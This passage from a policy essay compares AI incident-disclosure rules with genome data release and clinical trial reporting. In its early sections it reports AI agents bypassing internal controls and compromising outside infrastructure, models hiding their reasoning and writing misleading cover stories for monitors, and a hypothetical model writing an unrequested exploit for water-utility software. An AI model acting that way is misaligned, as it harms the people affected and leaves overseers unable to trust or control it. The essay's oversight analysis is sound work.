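# Rapid mandatory disclosure of frontier AI findings: what oversight gains and what leaks

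## What a disclosure rule requires and what can leak

Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI findings legally requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to tell someone outside the company what they have learned about those systems within a set time. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies it covers, based on the computing power that goes into a model, revenue or some other measure. A finding is anything a developer learns that a rule might make it disclose. Regulators want findings because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. But a report that informs a regulator can also help a rival company catch up or expose a dangerous technique to someone who would use it.

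The difference in knowledge is widest for models that the public cannot use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to them, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had great difficulty controlling them in internal tests. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to calculate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release, is called internal deployment.

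US law has no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained for Reuters in September in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Older laws written for other purposes cover some incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states have laws on notifying people of breaches of their personal data. But a developer that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear obligation to publish it if there is no breach, effect on investors or injured consumer. California, New York and the European Union have reporting duties for certain AI incidents, but Congress had not enacted a comparable federal duty by late 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,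 2026) found that none of the eleven, including one with incident-reporting duties, had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced only an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

### Four kinds of finding

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup.

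Evaluation results record what a model can do or tends to do when tested. Some of Mills's sources described tests in which the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Research methods are ways of building, training or controlling a model. One example is a new way to reward a model during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress.

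The remaining kind of finding is a discovery a model makes about the world, which may have nothing to do with AI. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a more than 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A new weakness in an encryption product would also be this kind of finding.

These kinds of findings can overlap. Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, so an evaluation became an incident. Some findings also stay sensitive longer than others. A report on a software flaw loses most of its danger once the flaw is fixed, whereas a training method stays useful to a rival for as long as it works.

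### What overseers do with a report

The most urgent use of disclosure is to warn affected parties. A hospital or software company needs to know which of its systems are at risk, from what, and what to do about it, but not how the developer trained the model.

Regulators need more, because they have to judge the risk and choose a response. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a report on new cyber or biological capabilities, which national security experts in government could use to propose further evaluations or new safeguards. This works only if the agency has staff who can understand the report and the legal power to act on it.

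Reports also let outsiders check what companies claim. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, but it needs evidence that the company's claims were false. A developer's own report is weak evidence because the developer chooses what goes into it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a "trust but verify" approach, with protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test the models.

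Learning from repeated failures requires many reports in a comparable form. If twenty agents get round a restriction in the same way, that points to a fault in training, whereas a single case may be a one-off. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses for this reason, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the regulator.

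People who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, so using reports to punish mistakes makes it harder to learn from them. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely have both goals. They suggest that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems.

### The six choices in every rule

A disclosure rule has to specify the trigger, the reporting deadline, the recipient, the content, the protection of the report and the penalty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, covers all six in one short text. According to LegiScan's page on the bill (2026), its sponsor introduced it on 25 June and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

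The trigger is the event or fact that requires a developer to report. In Wei and Heim's sequence, a hazard inside a system becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world, and the situation can then end in a near miss or in harm. An earlier trigger gives the authorities more warning and more reports to read. The House bill sets the trigger very early. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, attempts to steal its weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), and the mere capability to help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or the automation of AI research. Near misses count only if luck or an outsider prevented the harm, so a developer whose own safeguards stopped the event would not have to report it under the near-miss clause.

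The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, has a narrower trigger. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), its "critical safety incident" covers access to or theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer that materially raises the risk. Bommasani and colleagues favour starting with a narrow definition and widening it later based on the reports received, because over-inclusive systems in other fields have obscured the important cases. Others want every incident and near miss reported, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

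A disclosure duty also depends on what the developer notices. Under the House bill, the reporting period starts when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. Yan and colleagues (2025, cited in Sidhu and colleagues) found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

The House bill requires developers to report within seven days, and sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way. Existing deadlines in California and the EU range from 24 hours to 15 days. A developer with a short deadline will often not yet know the cause or how many people the event has affected, so the bill accepts incomplete first reports and requires supplements. Similarly, in the European Commission's draft template, the first report covers the likely cause and the final report covers the root cause.

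Possible recipients include a regulator, the affected party, trusted experts, other developers and the public. The House bill names the Secretary of Commerce. Kolt and colleagues would send information on risks, incidents and safeguards to government, independent experts and developers that contribute reports of their own. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to spot harm from a technology.

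Existing templates require different content because the bodies that wrote them disagree about what a report is for. The European Commission's form focuses on identifying the product, down to its serial number and software version. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development asks more about how and where people were using the system. A page may be enough if the report only has to flag a case for investigators, but anyone who has to work out the cause from it needs logs and technical documents.

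A disclosure rule's protections limit who may later see a report and how they may use it. The House bill exempts reports from public-records laws and preserves trade secrets. It also bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and stops governments from using the information to regulate that developer. Governments may still use the information to head off a risk to public safety, and anyone who can prove the facts from another source may still sue. Such strong protections make it less risky for a company to be candid, but somewhat harder for outsiders to hold it to account.

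The House bill sets a penalty of up to $2 million and treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. A fine does not guarantee that developers will report. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

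Suppose engineers give an unreleased model a routine coding task. Without being asked, the model finds a chain of flaws in control software that many water utilities run, and writes a program that exploits them. Nobody runs the program. This probably isn't a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act's definition, because no weights have leaked, nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived anyone. The table compares the House bill with a hypothetical rule that requires immediate publication. The comparison assumes that Commerce has designated the model as one the House bill covers.

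| Choice | AI Incident Reporting Act | Invented public rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The dangerous capability | The dangerous capability |
| Reporting deadline | 7 days, or less if harm is imminent | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Everyone, through a website |
| Content | What happened, when the developer found out, the vulnerability as far as known, the implications for security | The full test record, including the attack program |
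| Protection | No release under public-records laws, no use as evidence against the developer | None |
| Penalty | Up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation | The same |

Under the public rule, the utilities learn of the danger within a day, but so does anyone who wants to attack them, and those attackers have a working attack program while no repair is available. Under the House bill, attackers learn nothing from the report as long as it stays secret. The utilities and the software's maker also learn nothing unless Commerce or the developer decides to tell them, because the bill doesn't require anyone to warn them.

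### Four ways a disclosure can leak

An existence proof is the bare knowledge that something can be done. If a developer reveals that its model can find serious flaws in industrial software, rivals and attackers learn that searching for such flaws with AI is worth paying for, even if they see neither the flaws nor the model.

A disclosure can also reveal how a model was built. Details of its architecture, training data or reward scheme would spare a competitor months of failed experiments. Kolt and colleagues would keep such details between the developer and the government. Under their plan, an incident report would describe the hazardous use but not how the developer built the model. They concede that the line is hard to draw. A technique for making a model follow instructions safely is a safeguard that also contributes to the model's capabilities.

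The water-utility case shows a third channel, in which a report serves as a guide to misuse or to an unrepaired weakness. A reader can use such a report without having a frontier model of their own. The dangers Kolt and colleagues list include both outsiders who intercept a report and legitimate recipients who abuse it.

Finally, a report can expose a developer's position and timing. The date a company discovered a capability, or a description of its next training run, helps a rival estimate the length of the company's lead, and the rival may then hurry a release or change its own research. Removing the company's name helps only a little when few companies could have produced the result, and Kolt and colleagues note that the tests in a report can be enough to identify the developer.

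Competitive leakage is information that helps rival developers catch up. It can leak through any of these routes, though methods and timing matter most. Capability diffusion is broader and means that an ability spreads from its first holder to others, including people who would misuse it.

Confidentiality works best for methods and guides to misuse, because their details can be kept in one secure office or left out of the report. It works in part for position and timing, as long as the recipient's visible actions do not expose the company. An existence proof is the hardest to keep secret, because it can be stated in one sentence without any technical detail. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of a report that presents an imminent risk of serious harm, and could share any report with other agencies. Even if all of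 them kept quiet, an attentive reader could infer where to look from a sudden government order to replace a piece of software.

Secrecy also keeps people from protecting themselves against dangers they haven't been told about. For specific vulnerabilities, Bommasani and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw are told before the public. They think general facts about a risk can be public from the start, especially where the risk has already appeared in other models.

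## The human genome project's 24-hour release rule

The best-known rule for fast disclosure comes from the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, called bases, in human DNA. The project ran from 1990 to 2003, and from 1996 its leaders asked laboratories to put new sequence online every day, often long before publishing a journal article.

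The rule broke with normal practice. In the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, the institute's scientific director, David Haussler, recalls that successful investigators used to keep their data for as long as they could. Since 1992 the project's two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, had let scientists keep their data for six months so that they could check the data, get some advantage from them and apply for patents.

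*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) uses interviews, private notes and meeting transcripts to trace daily release back to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. John Sulston in Cambridge, England, and Robert Waterston in St. Louis had mapped the worm's genome by passing unfinished results between laboratories, which helped them catch errors and avoid duplicating work. In February 1996 they proposed the same practice for human DNA at a meeting in Bermuda sponsored by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. About 50 scientists and officials were invited.

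### What the Bermuda Principles required

Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software joins the overlapping fragments into longer assemblies. Sulston wrote the proposed terms on a whiteboard. Laboratories would automatically release assemblies longer than 1,000 bases, "preferably daily", on their own websites. They would send finished sequence immediately to the public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan, which already exchanged data daily. Sulston and Waterston chose 1,000 bases because they thought shorter assemblies were unlikely to be accurate. The second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, raised the threshold to 2,000 bases and defined finished sequence as having at most one error per 10,000 bases. The third, in 1998, extended the principles to the mouse, and later that year the project applied them to all the other species it was sequencing.

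The official text is less strict than the rule's reputation suggests. The summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* doesn't mention 24 hours. It calls for release "as soon as possible" and adds that "in some centres" assemblies above 1,000 bases would be released automatically each day. But in 1998 Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, told a U.S. House committee that the standards required release within 24 hours.

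Supporters gave several reasons for the rule. About 99% of the human genome was still unsequenced in 1996, and journals were too slow to keep centres up to date with each other's work. The official text also says that the principles should prevent large centres from gaining "a privileged position" in exploiting the sequence. Another reason was that companies, and for a time the NIH itself, had applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody understood. An invention must be new to be patented, so publishing the raw sequence blocked most such claims. In the United States, patents on genes with a known use were still possible.

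None of these reasons clearly required release within a day. Other projects of the time, which Maxson Jones and colleagues describe, allowed much longer:

| Project or policy | Time before public release |
| --- | --- |
| NIH and Department of Energy policy, 1992 | 6 months |
| *Arabidopsis* (a plant) genome project | 3 months |
| Mouse and human marker maps | 30 days, previously 90 |
| Merck Gene Index, 1994 onwards | 48 hours |
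| Bermuda Principles, 1996 | Daily where possible |
| German genome programme, until 1998 for sequencing | Up to 9 months |
| Japanese programme, finished sequence, 1998 | Up to 6 months |

Some scientists objected that a day was too short to check anything. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the 1996 meeting and later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to tell whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a private non-profit sequencing institute, argued in *Science* against imposing nightly release on every laboratory. Supporters answered that the daily files were only preliminary. Sulston's laboratory, the Sanger Centre, labelled them incomplete and possibly wrong, and GenBank, the American database, later set up a separate division for unfinished sequence.

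### Enforcement through grants and membership

The delegates in Bermuda voted by a show of hands, and most of them had no authority to bind the agencies that paid them. Collins wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place in his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together funded 90% of the project's human sequencing, gave the rule its force. The Trust made the principles a condition of its sequencing grants in 1996. In April of that year, the NIH put a looser version, release "as rapidly as possible", into the grants for its pilot sequencing centres. The NIH could not simply forbid patents, because a 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, lets grantees own inventions they make with public money, so it told grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor their patent filings.

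Centres also put pressure on one another. At the annual meetings they compared what each had promised with what it had released. From 1997, a centre could reserve regions of the genome totalling at most about three times the sequence it had released the year before, so one that withheld data would have less to work on the following year.

Governments outside the United States had a particular reason to resist. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries had no grace period, so a scientist there who released a sequence within a day could lose the right to patent even a genuine discovery based on it. The German research ministry let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a consortium of eight drug and chemical companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and a senior Department of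 Energy official wrote to the ministry that continuing this policy would mean Germany was not taking part in the project. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from this policy. It later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it couldn't trace any patents directly to the companies' privileged access.

Japan received a similar letter in 1998. Its funding agency never adopted a written policy of daily release but informally allowed its scientists to follow the principles. The French national sequencing centre applied the rule to its own projects but could not promise to follow it in collaborations with other laboratories. China had to accept daily release to join the project in 1999.

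Even so, some centres were still releasing data only every three months in 1997. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that laboratories hardly ever followed the daily standard literally, especially before 1998. The standard worked more as an ideal that made long delays hard to defend.

### Credit for the laboratories that produced the data

A scientist's career depends on published papers, and a laboratory that posted its data every night could see someone else publish the analysis first. The worm biologists had dealt with this through a custom that their central laboratories would not use new data before others could. This gave the wider community confidence in the system, but it was a lot to expect of the people doing the sequencing.

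In 2000 the NIH's genome institute tried dividing publication rights differently. The laboratories that produced a sequence kept the right to publish the first assembly and the broad analysis of it, while anyone could publish on particular genes. In 2003 the Wellcome Trust called a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, partly because of disputes over who could publish what from unpublished data. Under the resulting agreement, producers should release data early and without restriction, users should acknowledge the producers properly, and funders should pay for the databases. The agreement covered "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to create data for other scientists, and called for rapid, but not necessarily daily, release. A meeting in Toronto in 2009 helped extend the approach to other kinds of genetic data and to protein data.

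These agreements tried to protect the producers' credit without delaying anyone's access. Most had no formal means of enforcement, so they relied on scientists caring about their reputation with other scientists, which might matter less to a company.

### What Celera gained from the public data

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years. Celera would break the whole genome into random fragments and assemble them by computer, without first building the detailed maps that the public project used. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database and patent selected genes. Venter promised to release data every three months. When the public project's leaders objected, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (*The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*). According to Maxson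 Jones and colleagues, Celera never made the quarterly releases.

The daily release rule was a clear case of competitive leakage, because Celera could read everything the public project produced while the public project saw almost nothing of Celera's data until 2001. When both sides published their draft genomes in February 2001, Celera's draft had used the public data as well as its own.

How much Celera had depended on the public data was disputed for years. The Sanger Institute, a party to the dispute, made the case against the company in *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain*. Celera had cut the public sequence into artificial fragments, which its paper called "faux reads", and counted them as equivalent to random fragments covering the genome 2.9 times. The institute argued that random fragments would have left many gaps, but these were evenly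 spaced and left none, so they preserved the completeness of public data that covered the genome 7.5 times. On Celera's side, Istrail and colleagues (2004), in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, described an assembly the company made in 2001 from 27 million of its own reads, which covered the genome 5.3 times. That suggests Celera could have produced a genome without the public data, but it doesn't settle how much the public data improved the draft it published.

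The public project survived the leak. Its funders moved the target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and concentrated the work in five large centres, and the Wellcome Trust committed more money. At a June 1998 House hearing on whether the public project was still needed, Collins cited daily release as a reason to keep it. The project aimed to produce a genome that anyone could use, so it could succeed even if a rival finished at the same time. A company that depends on staying ahead of its competitors would have much more to lose from the same rule.

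### What happened to the genes Celera held

Celera's draft also let researchers measure how much closed data held back later research. From 2001, anyone could view the company's data on its website, and academics could use them for non-commercial work. But users could not pass the data on, and companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. These contractual restrictions ended for each gene once the public project had sequenced it again, in 2002 or 2003.

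In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, revised 2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were in use in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

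Part of this gap existed before Celera restricted anything. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. In the first comparison, Williams adjusted for this using the number of papers published on each gene between 1970 and 2000. Williams then followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose once the restrictions ended. A third test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publication records did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the two groups should have been similar.

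In that last comparison, the two groups of genes were soon getting similar numbers of papers each year. But knowledge of what the genes did still lagged for the group restricted longer, and the data were consistent with an extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research. Across the tests, Williams estimates that later research and product development fell by about 20% to 30%.

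This is good evidence that restrictions on use can slow later work, even when they are short and everyone knows they will end. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of release speed. Both groups of genes in the main comparison were readable in 2001, but they differed in what people were allowed to do with them. The study doesn't compare release after a day with release after three or six months. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite the result as support for daily sharing, which the study's design doesn't justify. Their own history suggests that the public project could have beaten Celera without daily release, even if Venter had kept the promise of quarterly releases.

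Williams also cautions that researchers may have moved from Celera's genes to others, in which case total research fell by less than the estimate suggests. She adds that Celera's entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, which would have brought forward many discoveries that the study does not count.

### Data that should not be open to everyone

The reference genome came from anonymous donors. Later projects collected DNA together with medical records, and such data can identify a patient. Many health databases therefore let approved researchers analyze the data where it is stored and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States both work this way.

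Some biosecurity researchers now want similar controls for a small part of the data on viruses. AI models for biology learn from large sets of DNA and protein data, and one trained on the right data might help someone design a more dangerous virus. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of control for newly created data. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers general genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The highest covers data on changes that make viruses from families with pandemic potential more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. At the strictest levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment and could not export the raw weights of models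 trained there on high-hazard data.

There is only early evidence that such controls would work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses. But when some members of Bloomfield's team trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out of a model therefore helps only as long as other people can't easily get the data and add them back. That is why Bloomfield's team proposes controlling the data, though the proposal can't cover data that are already public.

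Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in how they sort the data into levels. They base the levels on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities come from experiments on what a virus does, but several models already predict how well viruses will spread or survive from genetic sequence alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing then greatly benefits public health. This exception would have to take effect within days to be of much use.

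### The conditions behind the rule

The Bermuda rule depended on conditions that may not hold for AI laboratories. Two public-minded funders paid for most of the work and could make release a condition of funding. The rule did not bind Celera, which did not depend on their money.

The data were also unusually uniform. A computer can check whether an assembly is longer than 1,000 bases and post it without anyone judging what it means. The databases that received the sequences had been running since the 1980s, and biologists already knew how to use them. AI evaluation results and accident reports have no such standard form, and somebody has to decide what to include.

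Above all, a day's worth of human sequence was close to harmless. Opponents of daily release worried about errors, lost credit and lost patents, and the project could correct an error the next day. Release could be automatic because no one needed to check each file for danger first. The most hazardous virus data does need that check, so publishing every result overnight doesn't make sense for it.

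## Clinical trials: registration, results deadlines and urgent safety reports

A clinical trial tests a drug or medical device on people, and the company that pays for it often hopes to sell the product. It can lose a lot of money by publishing a bad result, a worry the publicly funded genome laboratories did not have. US law therefore gives trial sponsors, the companies or researchers responsible for a trial, fixed deadlines for making results public. It also requires drug sponsors to warn the regulator of urgent dangers within days, through a separate, confidential channel.

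*Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing trial results which showed that the antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Doctors who relied on the published evidence therefore had too favourable a picture of the drug.

A company can easily hide a trial that nobody outside it has heard of. Suppose it runs twenty trials of a useless drug. By the usual statistical standard, about one will show a difference from placebo by chance. If that difference favours the drug and the company publishes only that trial, the drug appears to work, and outsiders don't know about the other nineteen. A public register of every trial lets them check which ones went unpublished.

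### Registration and results

In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires sponsors to post trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. The detailed regulation, known as the Final Rule, took effect in January 2017.

A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days after the first participant enrols. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the website, counts people as enrolled when they agree to take part after the informed-consent process. The entry names the treatment, the disease and the primary outcome, which is the main measurement for deciding whether the treatment worked. Without such a record, researchers can measure many things and present the best result as the one they were looking for. *Unreported clinical trial of the week* (DeVito, Persaud and Goldacre, 2018) describes a 2010 paper on a drug for nausea in pregnancy that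 wrongly presented some outcomes as primary and chosen in advance.

Sponsors must generally submit summary results within one year of the primary completion date, which is the day they collect the last measurement of the primary outcome. Publishing the results in a medical journal does not satisfy this duty. Phase 1 trials, which are small, early and mainly test safety, are exempt.

The 2007 Act required results only for products that already had approval, and the Final Rule added unapproved ones. A company still seeking approval for a product, or for a new use of it, can certify this before the deadline and delay the results for up to two years from the date of the certificate. The delay keeps the results from rivals when rivals could use them most. Sponsors can also request an extension for good cause or a waiver. In 2018, DeVito and colleagues found that the website's staff appeared to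 be granting certificates of delay even to sponsors that had applied late.

### Urgent reports during a trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the sponsor of a new drug to report some dangers long before a trial ends. The sponsor must report any suspected adverse reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days, or within seven days of first receiving the information if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The 15-day limit also applies to findings from animal studies that suggest a significant risk to people, so a sponsor may have to report before the drug has harmed any patient.

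eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the online text of the federal rule, defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated with the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Most such events never become urgent reports, which keeps the number of reports manageable. An event qualifies only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, the harm is serious, and the sponsor has not already told investigators to expect harm of that kind and severity.

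| Disclosure | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | 21 days after the first enrolment | The public |
| Summary results | 1 year after primary completion | The public |
| Summary results with certified delay | Up to 2 years after the certificate | The public |
| Serious, unexpected suspected reaction | 15 days | The FDA and the doctors running the trial |
| The same, if fatal or life-threatening | 7 days | The FDA |

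The urgent reports are confidential partly because a single case is hard to interpret. People in drug trials are often ill already, so one death seldom shows whether the drug or the disease was responsible. The FDA and the trial's doctors can use a report in ways the general public can't. The FDA can compare it with others and halt the trial if necessary, and the doctors can watch their patients more closely.

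Publicity could also spoil the trial. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor doctors know which patients are taking the drug and which a placebo. Details of a reaction could reveal who got the drug, and frightened participants might drop out. Independent monitoring boards therefore review interim results in private and can stop a trial that has become unsafe. For commercial reasons, the FDA also generally may not reveal even that a company has applied to test a drug, unless the application is already public knowledge.

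Public results can wait longer because doctors use them to compare how often a harm occurred in people who took the drug and in people who did not. The sponsor can calculate those rates only when the data are complete.

### How many sponsors comply

Patel (2021), in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, wrote that sponsors reported results on time for fewer than half of all trials and never reported them for nearly a third. Patel describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all sponsors published but each has a reason to withhold its own results.

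The newest official figure is only slightly better. In April, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of trials very likely to be required to report results had none on the website. The agency did not say which years the figure covered. The figure also counts results posted years late the same as results posted on time, so it does not measure how many sponsors met the deadline. On 30 March, the agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

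Some results missing from the registry are available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a December 2025 study, followed 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but 81% had results somewhere, including journals and conference posters, within five years. Some trials in the sample may not have been subject to the federal duty. Only 64% had been registered in advance.

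Enforcement can be slow, as one overdue trial shows. Duchesnay, a Canadian company, tested its nausea drug Diclegis against a placebo in 128 pregnant girls aged 12 to 17. The drug's effectiveness was already in doubt, because a reanalysis of an earlier trial had found no clinically important difference from placebo. In June 2018, DeVito and colleagues noted that the results of Duchesnay's trial were 87 days overdue. They knew this because the trial was on the public register, which their FDAAA TrialsTracker website checks for missing results.

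In March 2026, almost eight years after the deadline, the FDA sent Duchesnay a formal warning, *Submission of Clinical Trial Results Information Pursuant to 42 U.S.C. 282(j)*. According to the warning, Duchesnay had entered results in June 2022 but never completed the submission. Duchesnay and another company, Addex, received noncompliance letters in October, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

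A sponsor can owe up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation remains uncorrected after the 30 days following a formal notice. The government raises these statutory amounts for inflation. Even without the increase, a sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $3.4 million.

The FDA has hardly used these powers. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021. As of July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no fine for any of the eight. For six of them, it listed a response letter dated between about three and a half and ten months after the notice. Sponsors therefore seem to take formal notices seriously, but very few receive one. The much larger fines in the AI Incident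 Reporting Act would have the same weakness if the Commerce Department never imposed them.

Despite this poor compliance, the 2007 Act may have helped people outside the companies spot problems. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* found that after the law passed, the FDA received more complaints of harm and faulty products involving affected firms, and these firms had more recalls. The increases may reflect better reporting rather than worse products, because doctors and patients who know more about a product's risks are more likely to recognise a problem and report it.

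### What competitors learn from a failed trial

Companies have reason to think that rivals read their trial results. Kao (2022) found that firms in more competitive markets were less likely to publish theirs, and attributed this to fears of helping competitors and losing patents.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how companies react when a rival's drug fails. In a simple version of the decision, a company continues a project as long as *pV* − *c* is greater than what it could earn by doing something else, where *p* is the chance that the drug works, *V* is the payoff if it does, and *c* is the cost of continuing. A rival's failure lowers *p* if both drugs act on the body in the same way, and it raises *V* if both would have treated the same disease, because the company then has one fewer competitor.

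To see which effect was stronger, Krieger followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects in the two quarters after a rival's failure with projects of the same age and disease area that had no recent news of a rival failing.

When a rival drug with the same biological mechanism failed against the same disease, companies became 109% more likely to abandon their own project. An average project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any one quarter, so this increase would raise it to about 2.5%. When the rival drug had the same mechanism but targeted a different disease, the increase was 17%. When it targeted the same disease through a different mechanism, its failure had no detectable effect on average. Phase II failures did not affect whether companies abandoned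 projects in phase III, the final stage of trials, probably because the companies already had better evidence of their own.

In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired by buying a company for $1.25 billion.

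Two drugs with the same mechanism might also fail around the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. This is less likely to explain the result, because Krieger found no rise in abandonments in the three quarters before a rival's announcement. He roughly estimates that phase II projects would have run for 1,683 more quarters in total if companies had not learned from one another, and that companies reallocated more than $2 billion of research spending because of what they learned.

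Companies mostly learned of rivals' failures from press releases, investor documents and lists of drugs in development, so this evidence is not about the results deadline itself. Detailed results often came much later, if at all. Rivals responded to little more than the news that something had not worked, the reverse of an existence proof. A rule that delays the full data for a year or two therefore can't keep that news from competitors once the company has announced the failure.

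Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, tested the effect of the 2007 Act more directly. They compared companies that had more or less information before the law, since those with less should have learned more from it. Companies suspended significantly more ongoing drug projects after the Act and started fewer new ones. Learning from rivals' failures was the main reason, and companies short of money reacted more strongly.

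NEOMA, a French business school, reports in a summary of research on the law that the dropout rate in phase 2 trials rose fourfold between 2007 and 2012. This appears to be the total change over a period that included a financial crisis, so the law's effect was probably smaller. Until 2017, the law did not require companies to report results for drugs that never won approval, so it is somewhat puzzling that companies could have learned so much about failures from it. Trial registration and failed attempts to find new uses for approved drugs may explain part of the effect.

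Fewer projects can be a good outcome, because a company that abandons a hopeless drug saves money and spares patients a useless treatment. But companies may also give up on drugs that would have worked. AI developers could gain in the same way by learning which training methods failed elsewhere, though at the expense of the company that paid for the experiments.

### Registering AI evaluations in advance

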